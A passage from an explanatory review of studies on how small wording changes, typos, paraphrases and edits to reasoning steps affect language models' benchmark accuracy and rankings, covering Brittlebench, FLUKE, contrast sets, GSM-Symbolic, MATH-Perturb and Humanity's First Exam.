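People who use leaderboards mostly want to know whether perturbing the text changes the order of the models. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With six models, swapping two neighbouring models lowers it from 1 to 0.94. Even small drops in score can change the rankings, because models at the top of a leaderboard are often only a point or two apart.

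### Splitting the variance

A model may miss a question because it doesn't know the answer, or because of the way someone happened to word it. Romanou and colleagues designed Brittlebench to separate these two causes. Let *pᵢ* be the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly, and *p̄* the average of these shares. If every question has the same number of versions, then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² + (1/*N*) Σᵢ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

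The left side is the total variance in correctness. The first term on the right is the item part, which is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is the prompt part, which is large when the model's success on a question changes with the wording. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total.

For the four questions above, the calculation runs as follows:

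1. The shares 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.6, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
2. The squared distances from 0.6 are 0.16, 0.36, 0 and 0.04. Their average, the item part, is 0.14.
3. The values of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) are 0, 0, 0.24 and 0.16. Their average, the prompt part, is 0.10.
4. Brittleness is 0.10 / 0.24, or about 42%.

To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up its prompt parts and divide by the sum of its total variances.

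Because brittleness is a share of variance, it can be high even when edits barely affect a model. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right in half of their versions. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness is about 51%, which is higher than that of the model in the table. A model that gets every version of every question wrong has no variance to divide. Brittleness is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy.

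Guessing also raises the score. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a four-option question, and picks a different letter whenever the wording changes, will be right about a quarter of the time. The formula assigns that variation to the prompt part, although the underlying problem is missing knowledge.

### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It has 15 edits in four groups:

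- *Word edits* add typos, delete common words such as "of", insert spaces around punctuation or at random, and merge or split words.
- *Padding* puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- *Added context* gives the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrases* change the vocabulary, the syntax or anything the paraphrasing model likes. GPT-4o wrote them.

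They applied the edits to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval, where the model writes short programs, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The main tests covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three of these are from Meta's Llama family and three are from Alibaba's Qwen family.

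The table shows the two commercial models' results on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the drop in percentage points under the most harmful edit in the group, with that edit named in brackets.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy as written | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Word edits | 6.5 (random extra spaces) | 9.3 (typos) |
| Padding | 1.9 (quotation marks) | 0.8 (quotation marks) |
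| Added context | 1.6 (explanatory paraphrase) | 4.8 (explanatory paraphrase) |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 (new syntax) | 5.7 (new syntax) |
| Average of the groups | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Reporting only the most harmful edit in each group makes the group look worse than its typical edit. Putting spaces around punctuation, for example, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points. This way of reporting also puts word edits at a disadvantage, because that group has six edits and the others have three.

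The figures are also uncertain because they average over only six benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated them on random resamples of the six, the 95% interval for word edits ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The intervals overlap too much to tell which model is more robust to word edits.

Word edits lowered the open-weight models' scores by 7.1 to 9.4 points, so the commercial models had no clear advantage there. The commercial models did much better on padding, which lowered the open-weight models' scores by 5.4 to 21.6 points. Paraphrases hardly affected any model except GPT-5.

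The headline drop of "up to about 21%" is an extreme case. It comes from Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the text. (The March version put the maximum at 12%, the figure Tran quotes.) With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same padding lowered the model's accuracy to 10.7%, well below the score from guessing on most multiple-choice tests. The scoring software reads only a letter inside a special answer tag, so the model was probably often failing to give its answer in the required form, and the headline drop may not reflect a failure to understand the question.

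Word edits cut the largest Qwen model's accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied the broken spacing into their code, as in "return numbe r", which then didn't run. On GSM8K, added context raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of the combinations of edit and benchmark. Line breaks disturbed the order most, with an average rank correlation of 0.63, and spaces around punctuation least, with 0.91, which is equivalent to between one and two swaps of neighbouring models. Some of these models had nearly equal scores before the edits, and the 63% doesn't include the commercial models, so it is weak evidence about the top of current leaderboards. It does show that a lead of one or two points on a clean test is little evidence that a model is better. *Prompt-agnostic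 Language Models* describes a much larger earlier study, with 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instruction also changed the rankings.

Brittleness was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, whose total variance was lower. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the prompt. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, arguing that once models know most of the answers, the remaining differences mostly reflect wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing by the smaller models could explain its figure at least as well.

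### Single runs and minimal reasoning

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks its words partly at random. The full variance formula therefore has a third term for variation between identical runs. Estimating that term requires several runs, but Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once. The prompt part includes any random variation, so they describe their figures as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

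Claude Opus 4.5 was run with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and this reduced random variation in its answers. *MAWILE* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, provides some evidence that such variation can be small. Gemma 3 4B changed 0.3–0.4% of its verdicts when it saw the same items again, but 13.8–16.0% after edits that preserved the meaning. Gemma is a small model doing a different task, so the result may not carry over to GPT-5.

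GPT-5's accuracy fell by 3.7 points with spaces around punctuation, by 4.0 with a persona and by 4.6 with a free paraphrase, but padding barely changed it. It is unclear why such different edits would lower accuracy by nearly the same amount. Something else may have differed between those runs and the baseline, and repeat runs might have explained the pattern.

GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, a setting in which it does very little thinking before it answers. Many evaluators use this setting to save money, but it keeps GPT-5 below its best performance. Even the smallest Qwen model, with four billion parameters, scored higher on the unedited questions. Romanou and colleagues call the result a lower bound on GPT-5's performance on edited questions.

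Step-by-step reasoning made the drop smaller in a separate test, but the improvement, though real, was very small. On questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step and 2.8 when it didn't. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, so early errors may carry through to the answer.

Both of those losses are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 lost on the same three edits in the main results. The reasoning test excluded questions where the software could not find an answer in the response, so part of the loss in the main results may again come from answers in the wrong form, although the reasoning test probably also weighted the benchmarks differently.

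### Tests of newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The few robustness tests of these models are narrower than Brittlebench, but none suggests that the problem has gone away.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They put typos into 10% of the words in four benchmarks, including GSM8K. One kind of typo replaces a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard ("expkains"), and the other swaps two adjacent letters ("meltde"). They ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode off and on.

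| GPT-5.4 | No typos | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Reasoning made the losses larger. The exact difference between the modes is uncertain because each benchmark had only 100 questions, but the result is evidence against the idea that GPT-5 would have looked robust with reasoning turned on.

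Some of these typos probably changed the right answer. Swapping the digits of 15, for example, gives 51, which makes it a different problem. Zhu and colleagues found that when they swapped characters in GSM8K problems, four smaller models went from a correct answer to a wrong one 77% of the time if the swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Brittlebench avoids changing the right answer this way by keeping typos out of mathematical expressions. GPT-5.4's losses therefore overstate its sensitivity to harmless typos, though by how much is unclear.

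*MAWILE* compared three newer models as judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna and the much weaker Gemma 3 4B. But on conversations from the benchmark MT-Bench, harmless edits changed about 12% of DeepSeek's verdicts, 6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's and under 3% of Gemma's. On two other datasets, DeepSeek was the most stable and Gemma the least. Neither a judge's accuracy nor its stability on one task reliably predicted its stability on another.

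In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 620 science problems, each split into a conversation of 3 to 13 turns. Average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2% when they interfered with the conversation. Most of their 13 kinds of interference introduce a false premise, conflicting evidence or a misleading suggestion, and only a few resemble rewording, such as using a different scientific term or unit. The drop therefore mainly shows how well models resist bad information, rather than how well they cope with untidy text. Humanity's First Exam, a Google test from November 2026 described in the next section, also asks its questions in close variants.

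Results for small open-weight models are mixed. In *LANTERN* (2026), noise lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini by 10.6% on one benchmark, while the scores of some small models rose slightly on another. These small rises are probably due to chance, but they show that one model's result on one test is weak evidence about robustness in general.

### FLUKE: one small change at a time

Most of Brittlebench's edits change the spelling, spacing or layout of a text. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) draws on linguistics to test which properties of a sentence a model depends on. Its 17 types of edit cover spelling, capitals and punctuation, word formation, syntax, meaning, links between sentences, style and dialect. They also include bias tests, such as replacing familiar names with names from less-represented regions. For example, a spelling edit turns "everyone loves dogs" into "evryone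 loves dogs", and a change to the passive turns it into "dogs are loved by everyone".

GPT-4o wrote the edits under instructions to change as little as possible. Otmakhova and colleagues discarded versions that differed too much from the original, and people checked whether the rest were valid and whether the right answer had changed. This left about 100 items for each type of edit on each task.

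Their score counts changes in correctness. If *oᵢ* and *mᵢ* are 1 when the model is right on the original and the modified item, and 0 when it is wrong, then

*U* = (100/*N*) Σᵢ |*mᵢ* − *oᵢ*|.

Otmakhova and colleagues give equal weight to answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, arguing that either change shows dependence on the wording. For two tasks whose answers are not simply right or wrong, they adapt the definition to the task's usual measure.

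They tested three small, older models that they had trained for each task (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five large ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). Each *U* in the table is an average over the models tested on that task. They did not test the small models on the last two tasks.

| Task | Spelling | Active to passive | Casual style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 5.5 | 26.2 | 15.8 |
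| Spotting contradictions in dialogue | 4.5 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Finding names in text | 5.0 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Judging sentiment | 2.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Solving maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 9.8 | 11.0 |

Passives and casual style changed more answers than misspellings on all six tasks. With about 100 items per cell, many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the direction is the same on every task. Negation had an even larger effect on most tasks, at 30.0 for dialogue and 23.2 for instructions. But many of the negation edits change the right answer, so they test something other than robustness.

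The effect of an edit depends heavily on the task. Putting a sentence into the passive, which reverses the order of the two people in it, had a large effect on pronouns but a small one on maths. Changing capital letters had little effect on maths but a fairly large one on finding names, with a *U* of 15.3 for Llama 3.1 and 9.1 for GPT-5. This is one of the more direct signs in these results that models rely on a surface cue. Capital letters often mark names in English but don't make a word a name, and these models evidently give them considerable weight.

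Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. GPT-5 was the most stable model on pronouns, with an average *U* of 7.7. On names, it scored 9.3, which was worse than Llama 3.1 (6.4) but better than DeepSeek R1 (13.0). Telling GPT-5 exactly what kind of edit the text contained did not reliably help.

Otmakhova and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K and concluded that larger models are more robust only to superficial edits. Their figures support this for negation, where *U* was 22 for the smallest model and 18 for the largest, but not really for style, where *U* fell from 16 to 6. Nearly all of the improvement in spelling and style came between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and the 405-billion model did no better.

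### Why the two suites disagree

In Brittlebench, typos seriously hurt model performance, while paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5. In FLUKE, fluent rewordings changed more answers than misspellings did. If both results are right, the benchmarks must differ in something besides the kind of edit, and there are at least four possible explanations.

The clearest difference between Brittlebench and FLUKE is how much they edit the text. Brittlebench gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make, while FLUKE changes only a letter or two in the whole text. When Zhu and colleagues raised the share of words with a keyboard typo from 5% to 30%, the average GSM8K accuracy of four open-weight models fell from 61.9% to 19.1%. The amount of editing therefore explains why typos look so much more harmful in Brittlebench than in FLUKE, but not why rewordings look less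 harmful.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model that paraphrases a question also tidies it up, using more standard wording that other models handle better. In line with this, the free paraphrases raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B from 43.5% to 46.7%. But a model, GPT-4o, also wrote the rewordings in FLUKE, so model authorship can't be the whole explanation. The difference may lie in the request. A request for a paraphrase will probably produce standard prose, whereas FLUKE asks for casual English or Singlish, the creole spoken in Singapore, which move the text away from standard prose. The gains from paraphrasing are also inconsistent. Llama 3.1-70B improved by about 2 points without worked examples in the prompt, but lost 3 to 4 points with them.

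Brittlebench reports the net drop in accuracy, while *U* adds up changes in both directions, so the two scores can disagree about which perturbation is worse. Suppose a paraphrase turns 6 of 100 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, while a typo turns 5 right answers wrong and none right. The typo looks worse by net drop (5 against 0), but the paraphrase looks worse by *U* (12 against 5). This may well happen in practice, since Tran compared answers to school science questions item by item and found that dozens had changed while the average stayed almost the same.

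Finally, the tasks require different skills. Most of Brittlebench is multiple-choice questions, many of which test knowledge. A model that knows which planet is closest to the Sun can probably recognise the question in any grammatical form. To work out whom "he" refers to, however, it has to follow the structure of the sentence, which the passive voice rearranges. On GSM8K, which both suites use, the differences in FLUKE are in the same direction as on pronouns but much smaller.

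Random variation is a less likely explanation. FLUKE ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at temperature 1, which probably added some randomness to their scores. But randomness should affect misspellings and passives alike, so it can't explain why the difference between them goes the same way on every task.

On this evidence, the two suites don't contradict each other. Current models do worse on text full of typos, but a single typo usually has little effect. A well-written paraphrase has little effect on knowledge questions, though a change in syntax or register can matter a lot when the answer depends on sentence structure. A proper test would apply both kinds of edit to the same items, in equal amounts, and report both scores. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) does part of this by setting the same limit on how many words typos and paraphrases may change in an instruction.

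### Why some edits hurt more than others

Language models read text as tokens, which are common chunks of letters. A word such as "problem" is often a single token, but "porblem" breaks into several unusual pieces. Zhu and colleagues argue that typos do so much harm because they break up words, not because they add length. Adding "um" or "you know" lengthens a text without breaking up any words, and it hardly affected the models they tested. But breaking up more words doesn't always do more harm. Errors like those a scanner makes broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet they lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on GSM8K by only 4 points, compared with 16 for the swaps. Zhu and colleagues think the model had seen pieces like those before.

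An older study looked for a more general rule. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, asked whether the edits that harm a model most are also the ones it most easily learns to notice. They measured how learnable an edit is in three steps:

1. They took a set of texts and gave each a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that nothing in the texts could predict the label.
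2. They applied the edit to some of the texts labelled 1, in proportions from 0.1% to 100%. The edit was now the only clue to the label.
3. They trained a model on these texts and tested it on new texts labelled 1, with and without the edit. The difference in accuracy showed how well the model had learned to use the edit as a clue.

Separately, they trained the same kind of model on clean texts with the real labels and measured how much accuracy it lost when the test texts contained the edit. They did this for eight edits and four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, business reviews and question pairs.

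The edits that models learned to detect most easily also tended to harm their performance most. The correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 for film reviews, −0.82 for business reviews and −0.70 for question pairs. On film reviews, replacing letters with digits ("qui3t") was the easiest edit to learn, followed by replacing them with look-alike characters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these edits were easy to learn because both strongly affect how a text breaks into tokens, which fits the more recent explanation for typos. Adding altered texts to the training data also helped most against the edits that were easiest to learn.

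Zhang and colleagues planted a spurious correlation between the edit and the label. How readily a model learns that shortcut predicts how badly the edit disrupts it in ordinary use. They don't claim that one causes the other, and all the models they tested are now old. They also had to choose edits that leave a visible trace. For example, they excluded swapping "he" and "she" because a text with swapped pronouns looks like any other text.

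## What do tests show when a small edit changes the right answer?

A model that ignored every edit would pass any test made only of typos and paraphrases. To check that an answer depends on the right parts of the text, testers must also change those parts and see whether the answer changes too.

Edits that change the right answer are also useful for exposing shortcuts, because they can leave the misleading cue in place. Suppose a tester changes "Spielberg's film is a delight" to "Spielberg's film is a bore". A classifier that relies on the director's name will give both sentences the same label and get one of them wrong.

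### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied this idea to ten existing datasets. Experts, mostly the dataset's own creators, edited items from its test set by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. In a dataset about the order of events, for example, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA, and the edit changed "once" to "before". The experts kept the edits small so that any accidental cues would remain. They also worked without looking at a model's answers, so their items, unlike AdvGLUE's, aren't skewed towards one model's mistakes.

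The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes the set only if it answers every version correctly. A model's consistency is the share of sets it passes. Consistency is like worst-case accuracy, except that the correct answer can differ between versions. A program that always gives the same answer fails every set in which the edit changes the correct answer.

The table shows five of the ten datasets. Scores are out of 100, on each dataset's usual measure, and come from models that were at or near the top in 2020.

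| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Deciding if an argument supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Ordering events (MATRES) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Reading passages with numbers (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Working out what a phrase belongs to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

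The edited items might have been harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their score fell by 0.4 points on film reviews, while the model's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, a reading comprehension test, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. Harder questions may therefore explain some of the model's drop on Quoref, but they explain hardly any of its drop on film reviews.

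The lowest consistency in the table comes from a program that analyses grammar. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The program got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, the figure would have been about 30% (0.647 × 0.460), so getting one version right made it *less* likely to get the other right. A fixed preference for one answer would produce this pattern, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program mostly relied on which word usually goes with "with" and ignored the rest of the phrase. A standard grammar test, on which the same type of program scored 95.7%, did not reveal the problem.

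Many questions in DROP are about which of two events happened first, and they usually mention the events in the same order as the passage does. The model scored 47.3 when the researchers changed the order of events and 67.5 when they added a reasoning step. An extra step should make a question harder, so the lower score on reordered events suggests that the model relied on the order of mention.

HANS, the 2019 NLI test set, also tests models on items where a cue points to the wrong answer, but without pairing original and edited items. In its most revealing items, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, as in the judges and actors example. A merely confused model should score around chance on these items, while one that follows the word overlap should score well below chance. As with RoBERTa on the hard NLI hypotheses, a score far below chance is much stronger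 evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in accuracy.

Researchers have also trained models on edited pairs, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) called counterfactually augmented data. The hope was that a model would learn which words matter if it saw the label change when only those words changed. But a model can learn from these edits only about the features annotators changed. If they always replace "delight" with "bore" and leave "I checked my watch twice" alone, the model doesn't learn that the remark about the watch matters. It may even learn to ignore the remark, which now appears equally often with both labels. The benefit of such training should therefore be narrower than hoped, unless annotators vary all the features that could determine the answer.

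### New names, new numbers and irrelevant remarks

Maths problems suit this kind of test because a program can change the numbers and recalculate the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions. Every version of a question requires the same steps to solve.

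GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of its math questions, with one or two extra conditions. For instance, one version of a question about the price of a phone call adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. Another set adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

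| Accuracy (%) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, which would give models an advantage on the original numbers only. They also hypothesise that the models of the time could not reason genuinely and instead reproduced steps from their training data.

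The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. A score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a drop of a few points may be due to which 100 questions were sampled. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued that the analysis should allow for this variation. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with their assumptions but concede that the drops would not be statistically significant if those assumptions held.

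They also find the variation between the 50 tests surprising, since only names and numbers differ. Gemma 2 9B's scores averaged 79.1%, with a spread of about 3 points. If the model had a 79.1% chance of getting each question right, the spread would have been about 4 points. The variation shows that the model's answers depend on the version, because otherwise all 50 scores would be identical, but it is no larger than chance would produce.

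The drops in accuracy from irrelevant remarks are far too large for this objection to apply. These edits don't change the right answer, but they target a plausible shortcut. School maths problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so a model can do well by finding a use for every number it sees. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often turned mentions of a discount into multiplication, whatever the context. Showing the strong models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark did not restore their accuracy.

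However, some of these errors may come from cooperative reading, in which a reader assumes that details are mentioned for a reason, as they usually are. One question asks how much more the bread costs than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation is supposed to affect the answer. Human scores on the same questions would help separate this kind of misreading from a shortcut.

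Mirzadeh and colleagues further trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. Its accuracy rose slightly on new questions of that kind but fell on questions with two extra conditions. The experiment covered only one small model, but the result fits the concern that training on edited items mainly teaches a model to handle the kinds of edits in those items.

### When the old method stops working

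Changing 44 kiwis to 51 changes the answer but not the method, so a model that had memorised the method could pass without checking whether it applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of problems from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version has a new answer but can still be solved with the original method. The hard version resembles the original almost as closely, but the original method no longer works.

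In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. The second presenter is in the middle in only two of the six possible seating orders, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in some of them it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

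| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

o1-mini lost no accuracy on the simple versions but about 16 points on the hard ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard versions also require harder mathematics. Many involve larger numbers, more complex equations or fewer convenient symmetries, so even a model that used no shortcuts would lose some accuracy. The total drop therefore can't measure how often models misapply a memorised method.

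Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. Some of these responses ignored the changed condition, and others applied the old technique without checking that it still worked. The percentages are very rough because they come from so few errors.

Adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt helped nearly every model on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected many errors but also caused new ones on problems the models had solved before, so most models gained less than 5 points. The new errors are good evidence of the suspected fault, because the only change was that the prompt now contained a tempting but unsuitable method.

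The simple versions also expose a cruder form of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a small maths model, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after. Its success on the original training problems evidently depended on having seen them.

All the models in these two studies are now old. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only reproduce steps from their training data. But a model that can solve hard new problems may still misread a small change to a familiar one, so current models need to be tested for that specific error.

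### Humanity's First Exam

The closest thing to such a test is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). It has 544 questions that most people can answer without specialist knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant may rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, and its correct answer may or may not differ from the original's.

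Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If *cⱼ* is the number of correct answers to question *j*, the score for a family is

∏ⱼ C(*cⱼ*, 4) / C(6, 4), for *j* = 1 to 4,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Each factor is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. The product is the probability of getting 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question.

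| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct every time across a family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Most of that gap comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose a model answers three questions in a family correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times. It has answered 23 out of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have produced a family score of about 70%. Its actual score was 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated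 in a few questions.

On average, about half of the lost points came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Different models also tended to fail on the same variants. In one family about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions in that family had 11 wrong answers in total. The details of a question therefore matter, but these results don't show whether the models relied on a shortcut or found one picture harder to interpret.

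Another language model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the causes of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected. It attributed 73% to visual perception, such as miscounting objects, and 8% to answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. One such error is giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition has been changed. Huang and colleagues found the same fault in 2025, and current models still have it. It accounts for less than 1% of all the answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, but most of their questions don't alter a famous puzzle. A test made up entirely of altered puzzles could give a much higher rate.

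Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on text-based maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. By contrast, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning turned on.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how models handle text alone. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. Nobody tested whether people are consistent across the variants.

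### Changes to a model's own reasoning

Researchers can also edit the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers, while keeping the question and its right answer the same. These tests check whether the model detects a wrong step or continues from it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open-weight models partway through problems that all of them could solve. They made seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times, and it counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

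The models recovered in most cases, and larger ones usually did better. After a passage about the American Civil War interrupted a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. Such expressions of doubt became more common just after most of the changes and returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was supposed to be harmless. von Recum and colleagues had another model rewrite all the reasoning up to that point. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but after the paraphrase only about 8% did. The models seem to have continued in the more confident style of the rewritten text, and several stopped much sooner. Style therefore affected the answer even though the mathematical content stayed the same.

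It is less clear that the missing doubt caused the errors. The paraphrase was also the largest edit, since it replaced everything written so far, while the other changes affected only the latest step. To test the role of doubt, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change in a set of logic problems. This raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 3 percentage points after an early paraphrase and by more than 20 after an early switch to an unrelated topic. Doubt evidently helps models recover, but its absence may explain only part of the damage from paraphrasing.

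Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models on partial solutions to GSM8K problems, which came from the dataset and not from the models. A single arithmetic error in a solution reduced the accuracy of Ministral 3B, a very small model, from 80% to 22%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%. With only 100 problems for each kind of change, small differences between the stronger models could be due to chance.

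Changing the units also caused errors, for example when a partial solution gave a time in seconds instead of minutes. GPT-5.2 lost 8 points on these items. But many of the questions don't specify a unit, as Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct amounts in a different unit.

Results on edited solutions should be interpreted differently from results on edited questions. Given a solution in which 42 + 14 equals 54, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, so it used the steps it was given, including the wrong one. A model that still gives the right answer may have checked the steps, as Gemini 3 Flash did when it pointed out a similar mistake and recalculated the amount, or it may have ignored them. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that had memorized the answer to a question would get it right however corrupted the solution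 was.

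## Why do models still answer correctly when key words are removed?

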